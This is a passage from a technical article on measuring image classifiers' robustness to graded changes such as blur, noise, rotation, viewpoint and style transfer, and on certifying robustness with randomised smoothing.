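where o is the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If two observers are each right 95 per cent of the time, e is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Agreement on 93 per cent of the images then sounds high but gives a κ of only 0.26. On the sketches, most models made their errors on the same images as one another, while people made theirs on different ones. Over all 17 sets, even the best models agreed with people less than people agreed among themselves. A model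 whose averaged response curve lies exactly on the human curve can therefore still fail on many pictures that people find easy.

### Finding the label-preserving range

To turn human data into a limit for a test, a tester needs a measure of how much a picture has changed. The parameter of the transformation won't do, since the same blur destroys a small, distant car and hardly affects one that fills the frame. Hu and colleagues used *Visual Information Fidelity* (VIF). This estimates how much information a person could extract from the altered picture, as a fraction of what the same person could extract from the original. It relies on statistical models of natural images and of the visual system. Their measure of visual change is

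Δ = 1 − VIF,

with Δ set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. It runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for the loss of all visual information.

For each of eight transformations, the researchers sampled 1,000 photographs and applied the transformation to each at a random strength. They showed each altered picture for 200 milliseconds to five people recruited through a crowdsourcing site, who had to say whether it contained a car. The researchers then sorted the answers by Δ and looked for two thresholds, the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals and the point at which their answers began to differ from those they had given for the originals.

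| Transformation | Accuracy holds up to Δ = | Answers stay the same up to Δ = |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The accuracy column gives an estimate of the label-preserving range. To use it for defocus blur, a tester increases the blur on each photograph, computes Δ at each step and stops when Δ reaches 0.98. The distant car reaches this limit at a narrower blur than the near one, so each photograph gets its own range of strengths. This is better than setting one maximum width for the whole collection, although the limit is still an average over many people and pictures.

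The limits depend on the task and the data. Recognising a car, with only two possible answers, is easier than telling a dog from a sheep, so a limit of 0.98 is probably too generous for finer distinctions. On the small, coarse photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy under frost held only up to 0.61. The limits may also be too low for people who can take their time, because the pictures were displayed for only 200 milliseconds.

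The limit also depends on the sample size used in the statistical test. A drop of two percentage points may not be significant with 100 answers but will be with 10,000, so a larger experiment would set a lower limit even if human vision were the same. A tester could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a drop to accept, say five points, and setting the limit where the human curve has fallen by that amount.

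Hu and colleagues then tested 13 classifiers within these ranges and found that none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. This result is less serious than it sounds, because the test also penalised uncertainty in the measured drop in accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 times its standard deviation had to be zero or less, and the standard deviation was 0.61 points. ResNet-50 would therefore have had to score 1.0 point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which would have put it above 100 per cent, so no model with the same clean accuracy and that much uncertainty could have passed.

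The sizes of the drops are more informative than the pass mark. The drops were about half a point or less on ImageNet, while the largest on CIFAR-10 was 8 points, for a change of contrast. The models also ranked differently than on the fixed-level benchmarks. One CIFAR-10 model ranked first for JPEG compression on the benchmark images but fifth out of seven within the human range.

### Replacing five levels with a continuous curve

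Several of the same researchers extended the approach to 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). They used the 16 categories and 200-millisecond display of the laboratory studies, and collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted pictures and 50,000 on originals.

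Their score for a model is its average accuracy over all degrees of visual change:

R = ∫₀¹ A(Δ) dΔ,

where A(Δ) is the accuracy on pictures with visual change Δ. To estimate it, they proceed as follows:

1. Choose a photograph and a strength at random, apply the corruption and compute Δ.
2. Repeat this for 50,000 pictures and sort them into 40 equal intervals of Δ.
3. Compute the accuracy in each interval with enough pictures, and fit a smooth curve that never rises.
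4. Measure the area under the curve.

This largely removes the spacing problem that arose in the search for traffic-sign curves. Spacing the strengths differently changes how many pictures fall in each interval, but each interval keeps its weight in the integral.

ImageNet-C's five levels leave much of the same visual-change axis uncovered. Shen and colleagues counted an interval as covered if it held at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covered 56 per cent of the range for Gaussian blur, 44 per cent for Gaussian noise and 33 per cent for motion blur. The new test sets covered 97, 87 and 97 per cent. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C contained almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5, so it barely tested mild noise. This affected the results. Two models that were nearly tied on ImageNet-C differed over the full range, and the ranking of another pair reversed.

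Choosing strengths at random does not guarantee good coverage either. For shot noise, the amount of noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so few of the random pictures had mild noise, and coverage was only 59 per cent. The fitted curve estimates accuracy between the clean pictures, where it is known, and the noisier ones, but the estimate in that range is partly guesswork.

As visual change increases, human accuracy declines slowly at first, then drops steeply after a turning point, which for noise is at about 0.8. People responded in much the same way to all four kinds of noise, and in much the same way to all five kinds of blur, so one human curve can serve for each group. But beyond 0.8, the most robust models did better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise.

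To compare a model with people, Shen and colleagues compute

1 − (1 / H) ∫₀¹ max( 0, h(Δ) − m(Δ) ) dΔ,

where h is the human curve, m is the model's and H is the area under h. The index counts only the stretches where people are ahead, and it equals 1 if the model is at least as good as people everywhere. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.635 under median blur (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings), with an average accuracy of 53 per cent. Since this model was never ahead of people, dividing 0.532 by 0.635 gives the human average, about 84 per cent. Retraining on a set of about 12,000 images raised the network's average to 69 per cent.

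None of the 21 models reached an index of 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise, although three became more accurate than people once the visual change passed 0.85. One of the three was a DINOv2 model, which led the ImageNet-C ranking at the time. The gap between models and people was largest for blur.

This result may be consistent with the 2021 finding that the best models matched or beat people on most distortions, including uniform noise, because the two studies measured different things. A model can have a higher average than people and still fall below them over part of the range, which is enough to keep the index under 1. The studies also tested different models, and a crowdsourcing site offers less control over screens and attention than a laboratory. People kept their advantage under blur in both studies, so blur is a better-supported weakness of the models than noise.

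VIF suits changes to pixel values, such as blur, noise and contrast, but not geometric changes such as rotation. The method's fitted curve can never rise, so it would hide a recovery in accuracy like the one the traffic-sign network showed near 180 degrees. Testers looking for unexpected behavior should also plot the raw accuracies.

### Vision-language models

Recent work has moved on to *vision-language models*, which take a picture and a question as input and reply in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests eleven of them, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, on two sets of questions. MMBench depends more on what is visible in the picture, and MMMU-Pro depends more on reasoning. The benchmark applies 42 corruptions at three levels each and seven changes that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings.

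The main result is that more severe corruptions were not always harder for the models. A tester therefore cannot assume that a low level of corruption is an easy test, or that a model that withstands a high level of one corruption will cope with a low level of another. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones. All four model families have open weights, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

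Accuracy can even rise under mild corruption. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five levels. They observed such rises, but the models also got worse at spreading their confidence over the possible answers.

Accuracy can rise or stay the same even when blur makes a model less certain. Suppose, as an invented example, that a question has four options, the right answer is B, and on the clean picture a model gives A 0.45, B 0.40, C 0.10 and D 0.05. A slight blur changes these scores to 0.27, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.22. The model now answers correctly, which raises its accuracy, but it is close to guessing. On another picture, the score for the right answer may fall from 0.90 to 0.35 and still be the highest, so accuracy does not change. A response curve for the right answer's score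 would reveal the second problem, but the tester has to plot the scores for all the options to see the first.

Sui and colleagues also record whether a change persists at higher levels or disappears, which a single average cannot show. For their benchmark, they select pictures on which corruption affects the models' predictions. This makes the benchmark efficient at finding failures, but its accuracy figures do not apply to an ordinary collection of photographs.

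### Do synthetic corruptions predict performance on real photographs?

All these tests alter existing photographs with software, and the main objection is that success on them may be a poor predictor of success on new real-world photographs. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, some synthetic and some natural. The natural ones included video frames, ObjectNet's photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, and ImageNet-A's photographs that an earlier classifier had got wrong.

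Models that do well on ordinary photographs tend to do well on unusual ones too, so a high score on ObjectNet alone does not show robustness. The study therefore measured how much better a model did on unusual photographs than its accuracy on ordinary ones would predict, and called this difference *effective robustness*. Suppose models that score 75 per cent on ordinary photographs typically score 40 per cent on unusual ones. A model that scores 75 and 46 per cent has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 85 and 50 per cent has an effective robustness of zero if models at 85 usually get 50, even though both its scores are above average.

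By this measure, models that were more robust to synthetic changes were often little or no more robust to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied image collections helped most.

This is strong evidence against using a score on blur and noise as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence against testing with these corruptions. ObjectNet is hard because of its viewpoints and backgrounds, which blur and noise don't imitate. A blur curve still shows how blur affects a model, which is useful to someone whose camera often loses focus.

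A fairer test of synthetic weather is to compare it with real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) does this for *semantic segmentation*, in which a model labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. It compares how models perform on street scenes from the Cityscapes collection with added corruptions and on ACDC, a collection of similar scenes photographed in fog, rain or snow, or at night. Across many models, average performance on the two was highly correlated.

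*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern with the corruptions at severity level 3 and concludes that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. It uses the same real-world collection, so it adds little independent confirmation.

That conclusion goes further than a correlation allows, as three invented models show.

| | Clear weather | Synthetic corruptions | Real bad weather |
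|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

The synthetic scores predict the real ranking perfectly, but so do the clear-weather scores, so the synthetic test adds no information. Effective robustness was designed to remove this pattern. To show that synthetic corruptions are worth the effort, a study would have to compare models that perform equally well in clear weather and check whether the synthetic scores still identify the ones that do better in fog.

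The synthetic scores in the table are also 20 points too high, and even perfectly correlated scores can be off by any amount. The 2025 results therefore support using synthetic corruptions to shortlist segmentation models for driving in bad weather, but not to predict the chosen model's accuracy in fog. A manufacturer still needs photographs taken in fog to measure that. The results also do not extend to classifiers that face new viewpoints or backgrounds, for which the negative result of 2020 is more relevant.

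A single severity level also doesn't show where real fog would fall on a response curve. Researchers could find out by photographing the same street at several measured visibilities, say 400, 200 and 100 metres, and finding the synthetic fog strength that gives each model the same accuracy as the real fog at each visibility. If the same strengths fitted most models, synthetic fog strength could be expressed as visibility in metres, and a tester could read from the curve how thick the fog can get before a model fails.

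## Rotation: searching angles and certifying a whole range

Unlike synthetic fog, which needs calibrating against real fog, rotation has a natural unit, the degree. It also has only one parameter, so a tester can search its angles far more thoroughly than the settings of a mixture of five transformations. For some classifiers, a proof can cover every angle in a range, including untested ones. Both the search and the proof depend on the effect of applying the same transformation twice.

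### Repeating and undoing a transformation

Turning a sheet of paper by 15 degrees and then by another 15 turns it by 30 in total, and turning it back by 30 degrees undoes both. If λ(x; a) is the picture x rotated by a degrees, then

λ(λ(x; a); b) = λ(x; a + b), and λ(λ(x; a); −a) = x.

Gaussian blur follows a similar rule, except that the squares of the widths add up. A blur of 3 pixels followed by one of 4 equals a single blur of 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Li and colleagues therefore use the squared width as the strength, so that the strengths of successive blurs add. Further blurring can't undo a blur, since a squared width is never negative. Testers should account for this rule when building a test curve, because blurring the previous picture by another pixel at each step gives a width of only 3.2 pixels after ten steps, not 10.

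Brightness and contrast combine in a less obvious way. Suppose one step adds b₁ to every pixel and multiplies the result by c₁, and the next step does the same with b₂ and c₂. Together they give

c₂ · ( c₁ · (x + b₁) + b₂ ) = c₁c₂ · ( x + b₁ + b₂/c₁ ),

which is again a single change of brightness followed by a single change of contrast. If the first step doubles the contrast, a brightening of 0.1 in the second step counts as only 0.05. This holds as long as the software doesn't clip any pixel values.

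Li and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice always equals applying it once at a strength that depends only on the first two strengths, not on the picture. Gaussian blur qualifies, and so does the combination of brightness and contrast. Whether translation qualifies depends on how the software fills the strip that the shift leaves empty. If it uses black, shifting a picture 10 pixels right and then 10 left leaves a black strip on the right, and no single shift produces that picture.

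### Interpolation

A rotated pixel grid does not line up with the original one. For each pixel of the new picture, the software looks up where it came from in the old picture. That point usually lies between four pixels. *Bilinear interpolation* takes a weighted average of the four, with more weight on the nearer ones:

p = (1−u)(1−v)·p₀₀ + u(1−v)·p₁₀ + (1−u)v·p₀₁ + uv·p₁₁,

where u and v, both between 0 and 1, give the horizontal and vertical position of the point within the square formed by the four pixels.

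For example, shifting a row of five pixels sideways by half a pixel replaces each value with the average of two neighbouring values.

| | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Half a pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Half a pixel to the right, twice | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| One whole pixel to the right | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Half a pixel to the right, then back | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 |

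Two half steps blur the bright pixel, while one whole step moves it intact. Shifting back by half a step does not restore the original either. A rotation has the same defects because it moves most pixels by fractions of a pixel. Li and colleagues give the example of a picture rotated twice by 15 degrees, which looks very similar but not identical to the same picture rotated once by 30. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) point out that rotating a picture back does not recover the original, which makes proofs about rotation harder.

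A tester should therefore rotate the original picture for every angle. If each picture is made by rotating the previous one, ten steps of 3 degrees interpolate the last picture ten times. Even a single rotation blurs the picture slightly, except at 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where pixels land exactly on pixels. A network that depends on fine detail could lose accuracy at 1 degree and regain some at 90 because of this blur alone.

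Some interpolation methods blur the picture even if nothing moves. Petrini, Favero and colleagues, in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, had to deal with this in 2021, when they distorted pictures slightly and smoothly, as if the pictures were printed on rubber. They measured

R = (average squared change of the output under a smooth distortion) / (the same under random noise that changes the picture equally).

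R was close to 1 for untrained networks and usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern networks after training. Across 15 network designs trained on CIFAR-10, the error rate was roughly 0.2 × √R, so an R of 0.01 corresponded to an error rate of about 2 per cent.

One of their two interpolation methods took a Gaussian-weighted average of the surrounding pixels. At the width they chose, 0.47 pixels, a pixel keeps only about 68 per cent of its own value, even at zero distortion. They applied the remedy used for JPEG compression in ImageNet-C and compared the distorted picture with an original smoothed in the same way, which makes the difference at zero distortion exactly zero. The results still depended on the interpolation method for movements well below a pixel, so they took their measurements at an average movement of one pixel.

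The same caution applies to small rotations of small pictures. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is 32 pixels wide, a 1-degree rotation moves the middle of an edge by 0.28 pixels, and a 3.6-degree rotation moves it by a whole pixel. The first few degrees of a response curve may therefore reflect the interpolation method as much as the rotation.

### Searching a grid of angles

A simple search tries a fixed grid of angles and keeps the worst result. The tester can also add small shifts to the grid. For example, 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts make 775 versions of each picture. A picture counts as a success only if the network gets all 775 right, so accuracy measured this way is lower than the average accuracy along a response curve.

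Engstrom and co-authors studied rotations and shifts in 2019. According to Li and colleagues, these changes degraded classifiers by 40 to 99 per cent on three image collections, including classifiers built to resist small pixel patterns. Li and colleagues' own tests of ordinary classifiers, with an attacker who tries random angles, gave these accuracies in per cent:

| Collection | Range of angles | Unaltered pictures | Random angles |
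|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | ±50° | 98.6 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 88.6 | 65.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 88.6 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | ±30° | 74.4 | 40.0 |

Testing at random angles or on a grid can miss failures. Suppose a classifier recognises a picture at every angle from 0 to 30 degrees except between 21 and 24. Grids with steps of 15, 10 or 5 degrees all miss the gap, while a grid with steps of 2 degrees finds it at 22. If gaps of this width occur at random positions, a 5-degree grid finds three out of five. If 200 of 1,000 pictures have such a gap, it would find about 120 of them, and the measured accuracy would be 88 per cent instead of 80.

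A grid is more likely to miss a gap when there are two parameters. If the gap is 3 degrees wide in each of two angles, a grid with 5-degree steps in both has a 36 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of finding it.

### Viewpoint curves

Such gaps occur in tests with rendered objects. In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) moved a virtual camera around a teapot and recorded the score for "teapot" every 2 degrees around a full circle. A small change of viewpoint reduced the score of InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier, from 100 per cent to almost zero. Researchers in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle, so the label-preserving range was the full circle and the drop was an error.

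Moving a camera around an object brings other sides of it into view, which rotating a picture cannot do. The software draws each view from a three-dimensional model, so it doesn't need to interpolate between photographs. Viewpoint is a natural family whose strength is an angle, though the tester has to choose which view counts as zero.

Hamdi and Ghanem also varied the height of the camera, from 10 degrees below the object to directly above it. With steps of 3 degrees, this takes about 4,000 views per object, or 1.6 million classifications for 100 objects and four networks. The resulting maps contained what they call semantic "traps": small regions where the network failed, surrounded by views it classified with high confidence. A tester who checks only a few views around a trap would conclude the whole area is safe.

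With eight parameters of 180 values each, a full grid would need 180⁸, or about 10¹⁸, pictures. Hamdi and Ghanem instead start from one view and grow a box around it, moving the edges outwards until the scores drop. This takes much less computation, because it only needs the scores at the corners of the box and of a slightly larger one around it. But the method can miss failures that the maps revealed, because it doesn't detect a region of low scores that no corner crosses while the box grows.

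The average size of these boxes, as a share of all views, serves as a robustness score.

| Network | Error rate on ImageNet (%) | Average robust region (% of all views) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.45 | 8.87 |
| VGG-11 | 30.98 | 9.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.85 | 16.79 |
| InceptionV3 | 22.55 | 7.92 |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict robustness to viewpoint. InceptionV3 made the fewest errors on those photographs but had the smallest robust regions. This finding is more durable than the percentages, which are weak evidence about current models because all four networks are about ten years old or older. The comparison also slightly favours ResNet-50, because Hamdi and Ghanem selected the objects by the average score that a ResNet gave them.

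Several networks failed on the same views of a cup, perhaps because ImageNet contains few photographs from those angles. But some views of a cup are harder to recognise anyway, so searching ImageNet for photographs from those angles would test this explanation better than the shared failures do.

### Distance along the curve

Equal steps in degrees can change a picture by very different amounts. Rotating a picture of a plain ball by 90 degrees changes almost nothing, while rotating one of a picket fence by 2 degrees changes many pixels. A common measure of this change is the *Euclidean distance* between the two pictures, the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences.

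A drawback of the distance from the original is that it does not always increase with the size of the transformation. In the row of five pixels, moving the bright pixel by one place gives a distance of √(1 + 1), or 1.41. Moving it by two places gives the same distance, since the new picture still differs from the original in only two pixels. A rotation by 360 degrees gives a distance of zero.

The tester can instead add up the distances between neighbouring pictures on the test curve. This length is 1.41 after one place and 2.83 after two, and it keeps growing throughout a full turn. The tester can also space the test angles at equal lengths along the curve, which puts more angles where the picture changes quickly. The length doesn't measure how hard the picture is to recognise, so people still have to determine the label-preserving range.

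### Same accuracy, different patterns

Equal accuracy over a range of angles can hide different responses within that range, as averaged errors on ImageNet-C can. *ML4ML* (Liao, Zhang and Chen, 2021) compared twelve CIFAR-10 classifiers with almost the same *robust accuracy*, about 66.5 per cent. Robust accuracy here is the share of pictures for which the classifier gives the same answer at every angle from −15 to 15 degrees, in steps of 1 degree.

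For each classifier, they compared every angle with every other. Let m(x; i) be the network's highest score for any label when picture x is rotated to angle i. The entry for angles i and j is

δ(i, j) = √( average over all pictures of [ m(x; i) − m(x; j) ]² ).

The 31 angles give a 31-by-31 table, which the researchers displayed as a coloured image. They drew similar images for values from inside the network. One would expect zeros on the diagonal, where each angle is compared with itself, and a smooth increase away from it. Some networks showed this pattern, while others showed abrupt jumps or responded differently to positive and negative changes.

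Three machine-learning professionals inspected these images and labelled five of the twelve classifiers as invariant to rotation and seven as not. The researchers list as an irregularity that the upright picture differs more from the two extreme angles than these differ from each other. This pattern is not necessarily a fault, because a symmetrical response curve can produce it. For example, if a network scores 0.9 at 0 degrees and 0.6 at both −15 and 15, the differences are 0.3 and 0. Interpolation can add to the effect because it alters every picture except the upright one.

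Liao and colleagues then trained a program to predict the professionals' labels from such images. For rotation on CIFAR-10, its best version agreed with the labels in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for a simple threshold on robust accuracy. Finding out whether the models that the experts rejected also fail more often in use would require tests on naturally tilted photographs.

### From a grid to a whole interval

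A finer grid makes it less likely that a gap goes unnoticed, but to rule gaps out, a tester also needs a limit on how fast the score can change. If the score f for "dog" cannot change by more than L per degree, then between two tested angles a and b it cannot fall below

( f(a) + f(b) ) / 2 − L · (b − a) / 2.

With scores of 0.9 at two angles 5 degrees apart and L = 0.1, the score stays at 0.65 or higher, so "dog" wins at every angle in between. With L = 0.3, the formula guarantees only 0.15, which is too low to prove that "dog" wins. The sudden drop on the teapot suggests that L is very large for ordinary networks. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this problem by building a new classifier whose answers provably cannot change that quickly.

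A *smoothed classifier* makes many randomly altered copies of a picture, has an ordinary network classify each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. Li and colleagues choose the random alterations to suit the transformation they want to cover, and call the method *transformation-specific smoothing*.

Blur is the easiest case. Suppose someone blurs a photograph by 4 pixels before giving it to the smoothed classifier, which then blurs it further by random amounts. Because the squared widths of successive blurs add, the network receives the original photograph blurred as before, but with each random squared width increased by 16. The added blur changes only how often each blur strength occurs.

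If the random squared widths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the proof takes one line. An extra squared width of a makes any given strength at most e^(a/m) times as frequent as before. The share of copies with a different answer can therefore grow by at most that factor. If p is the share of copies that the network called "dog" at first, then "dog" keeps its majority as long as

(1 − p) · e^(a/m) < 1/2.

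For a blur of up to 6 pixels, a is 36. The table shows the agreement this formula requires and the ImageNet results of Li and colleagues, all in per cent. *Certified accuracy* is the share of pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which the proof covers the whole range.

| Mean m | Agreement required | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
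| 10 | 98.6 | 59.2 | 51.6 |
| 20 | 91.7 | 53.2 | 48.4 |

More random blur makes the proof easier but the classification harder, so certified accuracy is highest with a medium amount. Since no program can try all possible strengths, Li and colleagues estimate p from 100,000 random copies and use a cautious lower limit. The certificate for a picture has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

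### Certifying rotation

This argument fails for digital rotation. If somebody rotates a picture by 15 degrees and the smoothed classifier rotates it further, interpolation produces pictures that are not exact rotations of the original. Li and colleagues call such transformations *differentially resolvable*. The picture at one angle equals the picture at another angle plus a difference image, and adding images is resolvable, because two additions equal one. They therefore smooth the classifier with random noise in the pixel values instead of random rotations:

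1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range and rotate the original picture to each.
2. For each rotated picture, add noise with standard deviation σ thousands of times and count the network's answers. Let p be a lower limit for the share of the leading answer and q an upper limit for the share of any other answer. The smoothed classifier then gives the leading answer for every picture within the Euclidean distance R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) ), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.
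3. Compute an upper limit M for the distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest of the N pictures.
4. If the leading answer is the same for all N pictures and M is smaller than every R, the smoothed classifier gives that answer at every angle in the range.

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, R is 1.16. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so a distance of 1.16 corresponds to a typical difference of only 0.003 per value. The angles must therefore be very close together.

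Step 3 sets the limit on *interpolation error*, as Li and colleagues call the distance between a picture at an untested angle and its nearest tested neighbour. They divide the interval between two neighbouring angles into many finer steps of size h and compute the squared distances there. Between two of these finer angles, the squared distance is at most

(squared distance on the left + squared distance on the right) / 2 + L · h.

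Here L is an upper bound on how fast the squared distance can change. The program computes it by adding up a contribution from every pixel in the picture. A pixel contributes more the farther it is from the centre and the more sharply the colours around its path vary. For a uniformly grey disc, L is zero. In an invented example with squared distances of 0.90 and 1.00 and L · h = 0.20, the squared distance stays below 1.15. The distance is then at most about 1.07, below 1.16, so the proof covers this stretch.

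The network has to classify noisy copies only at the main angles, not at the finer ones. Li and colleagues give an example for a CIFAR-10 picture with 556 main angles and 200 finer ones in each interval, which makes more than 100,000 finer angles. At up to 10,000 copies per angle, the 556 main angles could still require 5.6 million classifications. The program saves time by moving on as soon as R is known to exceed M and by stopping work on a picture at the first angle that fails. An ImageNet picture usually takes between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

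Rotating a square picture would also cause sudden jumps as its corners leave the frame. The software therefore blacks out everything outside the largest centred circle, which removes about a fifth of the picture. This also prevents black corners from revealing the angle, which was a problem in the stop-sign experiment.

### What the certificates are worth

The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and the smoothed classifiers of Li and colleagues on a sample of 500 pictures. The ordinary classifier is right on 74.4 per cent of unaltered pictures.

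| Transformation | Ordinary, random attack | Smoothed, unaltered | Smoothed, random attack | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur up to 6 pixels | 8.4 | 59.2 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| Brightness ±40% | 19.6 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Rotation ±30° | 40.0 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 30.4 |
| Scaling ±30% | 50.0 | 50.8 | 37.4 | 26.4 |

(For brightness, the paper's results table has 19.6 per cent, slightly below the 21.8 from its text mentioned earlier.)

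The method works very well for brightness. The smoothed classifier loses only about two points on unaltered pictures, and the proof covers nearly all the pictures it classifies correctly. For rotation, the certified accuracy of 30.4 per cent was a first for ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the smoothed classifier is 28 points less accurate than the ordinary one on upright pictures and slightly less accurate under random rotations. The ordinary classifier is therefore better for someone who only wants good results on tilted photographs, while the smoothed one is useful if a guarantee matters more than the additional errors.

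Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy at the worst angle, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. For rotation, the smoothed classifier's worst-case accuracy on the sample is therefore between 30.4 and 37.8 per cent. For 7.4 per cent of the pictures, the attack found no failure but the proof did not succeed. These pictures may fail at an untested angle, or the limits in the proof may be too loose.

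A sampled response curve shows at which tested angles an existing model fails, but it doesn't establish how the model behaves between them. A certificate covers every angle in the range, but it applies only to the smoothed classifier, and when certification fails, it doesn't show where the problem lies. Sampling the curve also requires far less computation, since 61 calls to the model cover the range from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 1 degree.

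The certificate also covers only the transformation as defined mathematically. For brightness, Li and colleagues did not clip pixel values, so a value of 0.9 brightened by 0.4 becomes 1.3, which no ordinary image file can store. If their attacks used the same unclipped images, part of the ordinary classifier's fall from 74.4 per cent may come from values that would never occur in practice. A real camera also loses detail when it clips bright areas, and the certificate does not cover that loss.

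Rotation also has a gap between what is proved and what happens in practice. Li and colleagues certified 26.6 per cent of pictures for a combination of rotation, a brightness change of ±20 per cent and an added pixel pattern with a Euclidean size of up to 0.05. The added pattern is meant to cover an attacker who performs the transformation imprecisely. But rounding the pixel values of an ImageNet picture to the 256 levels of an ordinary file changes it by about 0.4, and tilting the camera changes it much more, because the camera also records different light and noise. For some pictures the proof may have enough margin to cover these differences, but the reported percentage doesn't guarantee it.

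### Guarantees without the original picture

In use, a classifier receives only the rotated photograph, not the upright original. The proof above starts from the upright picture, so it can certify a test set but not an incoming photograph. Small pixel changes don't have this limitation. If adding a pattern of size 0.1 turns an original image x into x′, then x also lies within 0.1 of x′, so a proof for everything within 0.1 of x′ also covers x. This argument fails for rotation because rotating x′ back does not give x.

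Fischer and colleagues address this by working from the rotated picture alone. For every pixel of the unknown original, their method computes the range of values that could have led to the rotated picture. In the row of five pixels, a value of 0.5 after a half-pixel shift could have come from two pixels with values 0 and 1, or from two with value 0.5. Neighbouring pixels narrow the possibilities. The program then finds the largest interpolation error that any of the possible originals could produce and uses it in the proof.

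This gives the strongest guarantee but takes a lot of computation, and the wide ranges make the proof less likely to succeed. Their less demanding variants estimate the interpolation error from known pictures. One gives a guarantee that holds for a new picture only with a certain probability, and the other applies only to the test pictures themselves. The researchers report certified robustness to rotations within ±30 degrees for 50 per cent of pictures from Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This figure is not comparable with the 30.4 per cent on the full ImageNet, which is a harder task. Li and colleagues report that Fischer's method reached 16 per cent on the full ImageNet, and only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

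### Transformations without a formula

Li and colleagues need a separate mathematical analysis for each new transformation, and some transformations have no convenient formula. Pixelation, for example, is not resolvable. Averaging a row of six pixels in blocks of two gives a, a, b, b, c, c. Averaging that result in blocks of three gives (2a + b)/3 for the first three pixels and (b + 2c)/3 for the rest. No single block size produces these values from the original row.

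*GSmooth*, published a year after the final version of Li and colleagues' paper, extends certificates to such changes, including pixelation and zoom blur. It trains a second network to imitate the transformation. This network converts the strength and the picture each into a list of numbers, adds the two lists, and turns the sum back into a picture. This addition step makes the imitation easier to analyse than the original transformation. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to both the strength and the sum.

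The certified range is inversely proportional to a number M* that measures how far the imitation is from being resolvable. For perfectly additive changes, M* is 1. If M* is 2, the same agreement among the noisy copies certifies half the range. M* depends on the transformation, not the classifier under test, so the same analysis can be reused for several classifiers.

The proof applies only to the imitation, not to the real pixelation or blur. *GSmooth* bounds the effect of the imitation's error and describes it as negligible in practice. A tester who uses a different program for the same transformation would have to check this again, since two programs that rotate a picture by 15 degrees can produce different pixels.

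## Style transfer and generated changes: families whose strength has to be built

Unlike rotation, making a photograph look like a cartoon has no natural unit. To grade such a change, researchers usually have a neural network make it and vary a number inside that network. This lets them make changes that no simple formula describes, such as adding heavy snow or imitating a painter's style. But the network often alters the picture even at zero strength, and at high strength it can change what the picture shows.

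### Style transfer and its imperfect zero

Style transfer redraws a photograph in the manner of another picture, typically a painting. In a fast method that Huang and Belongie introduced in 2017, an *encoder* (the early layers of a trained image classifier) converts both pictures into several hundred feature maps. Each map holds numbers for how strongly one kind of pattern, such as a diagonal stroke, occurs at each place. Let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of one map for the photograph, and μₚ and σₚ the same quantities for the painting. The method replaces every value F in the photograph's map with

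F′ = σₚ · (F − μ)/σ + μₚ.

A *decoder*, a second network trained to turn feature maps back into pictures, produces the result. High values in the feature maps stay high relative to their neighbours, which preserves the layout. The maps' averages and spreads now match those of the painting's maps, which brings in its colours and brushwork.

To give the change a strength, the method blends the two sets of maps before decoding:

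picture at strength s = D( (1 − s)·F + s·F′ ),

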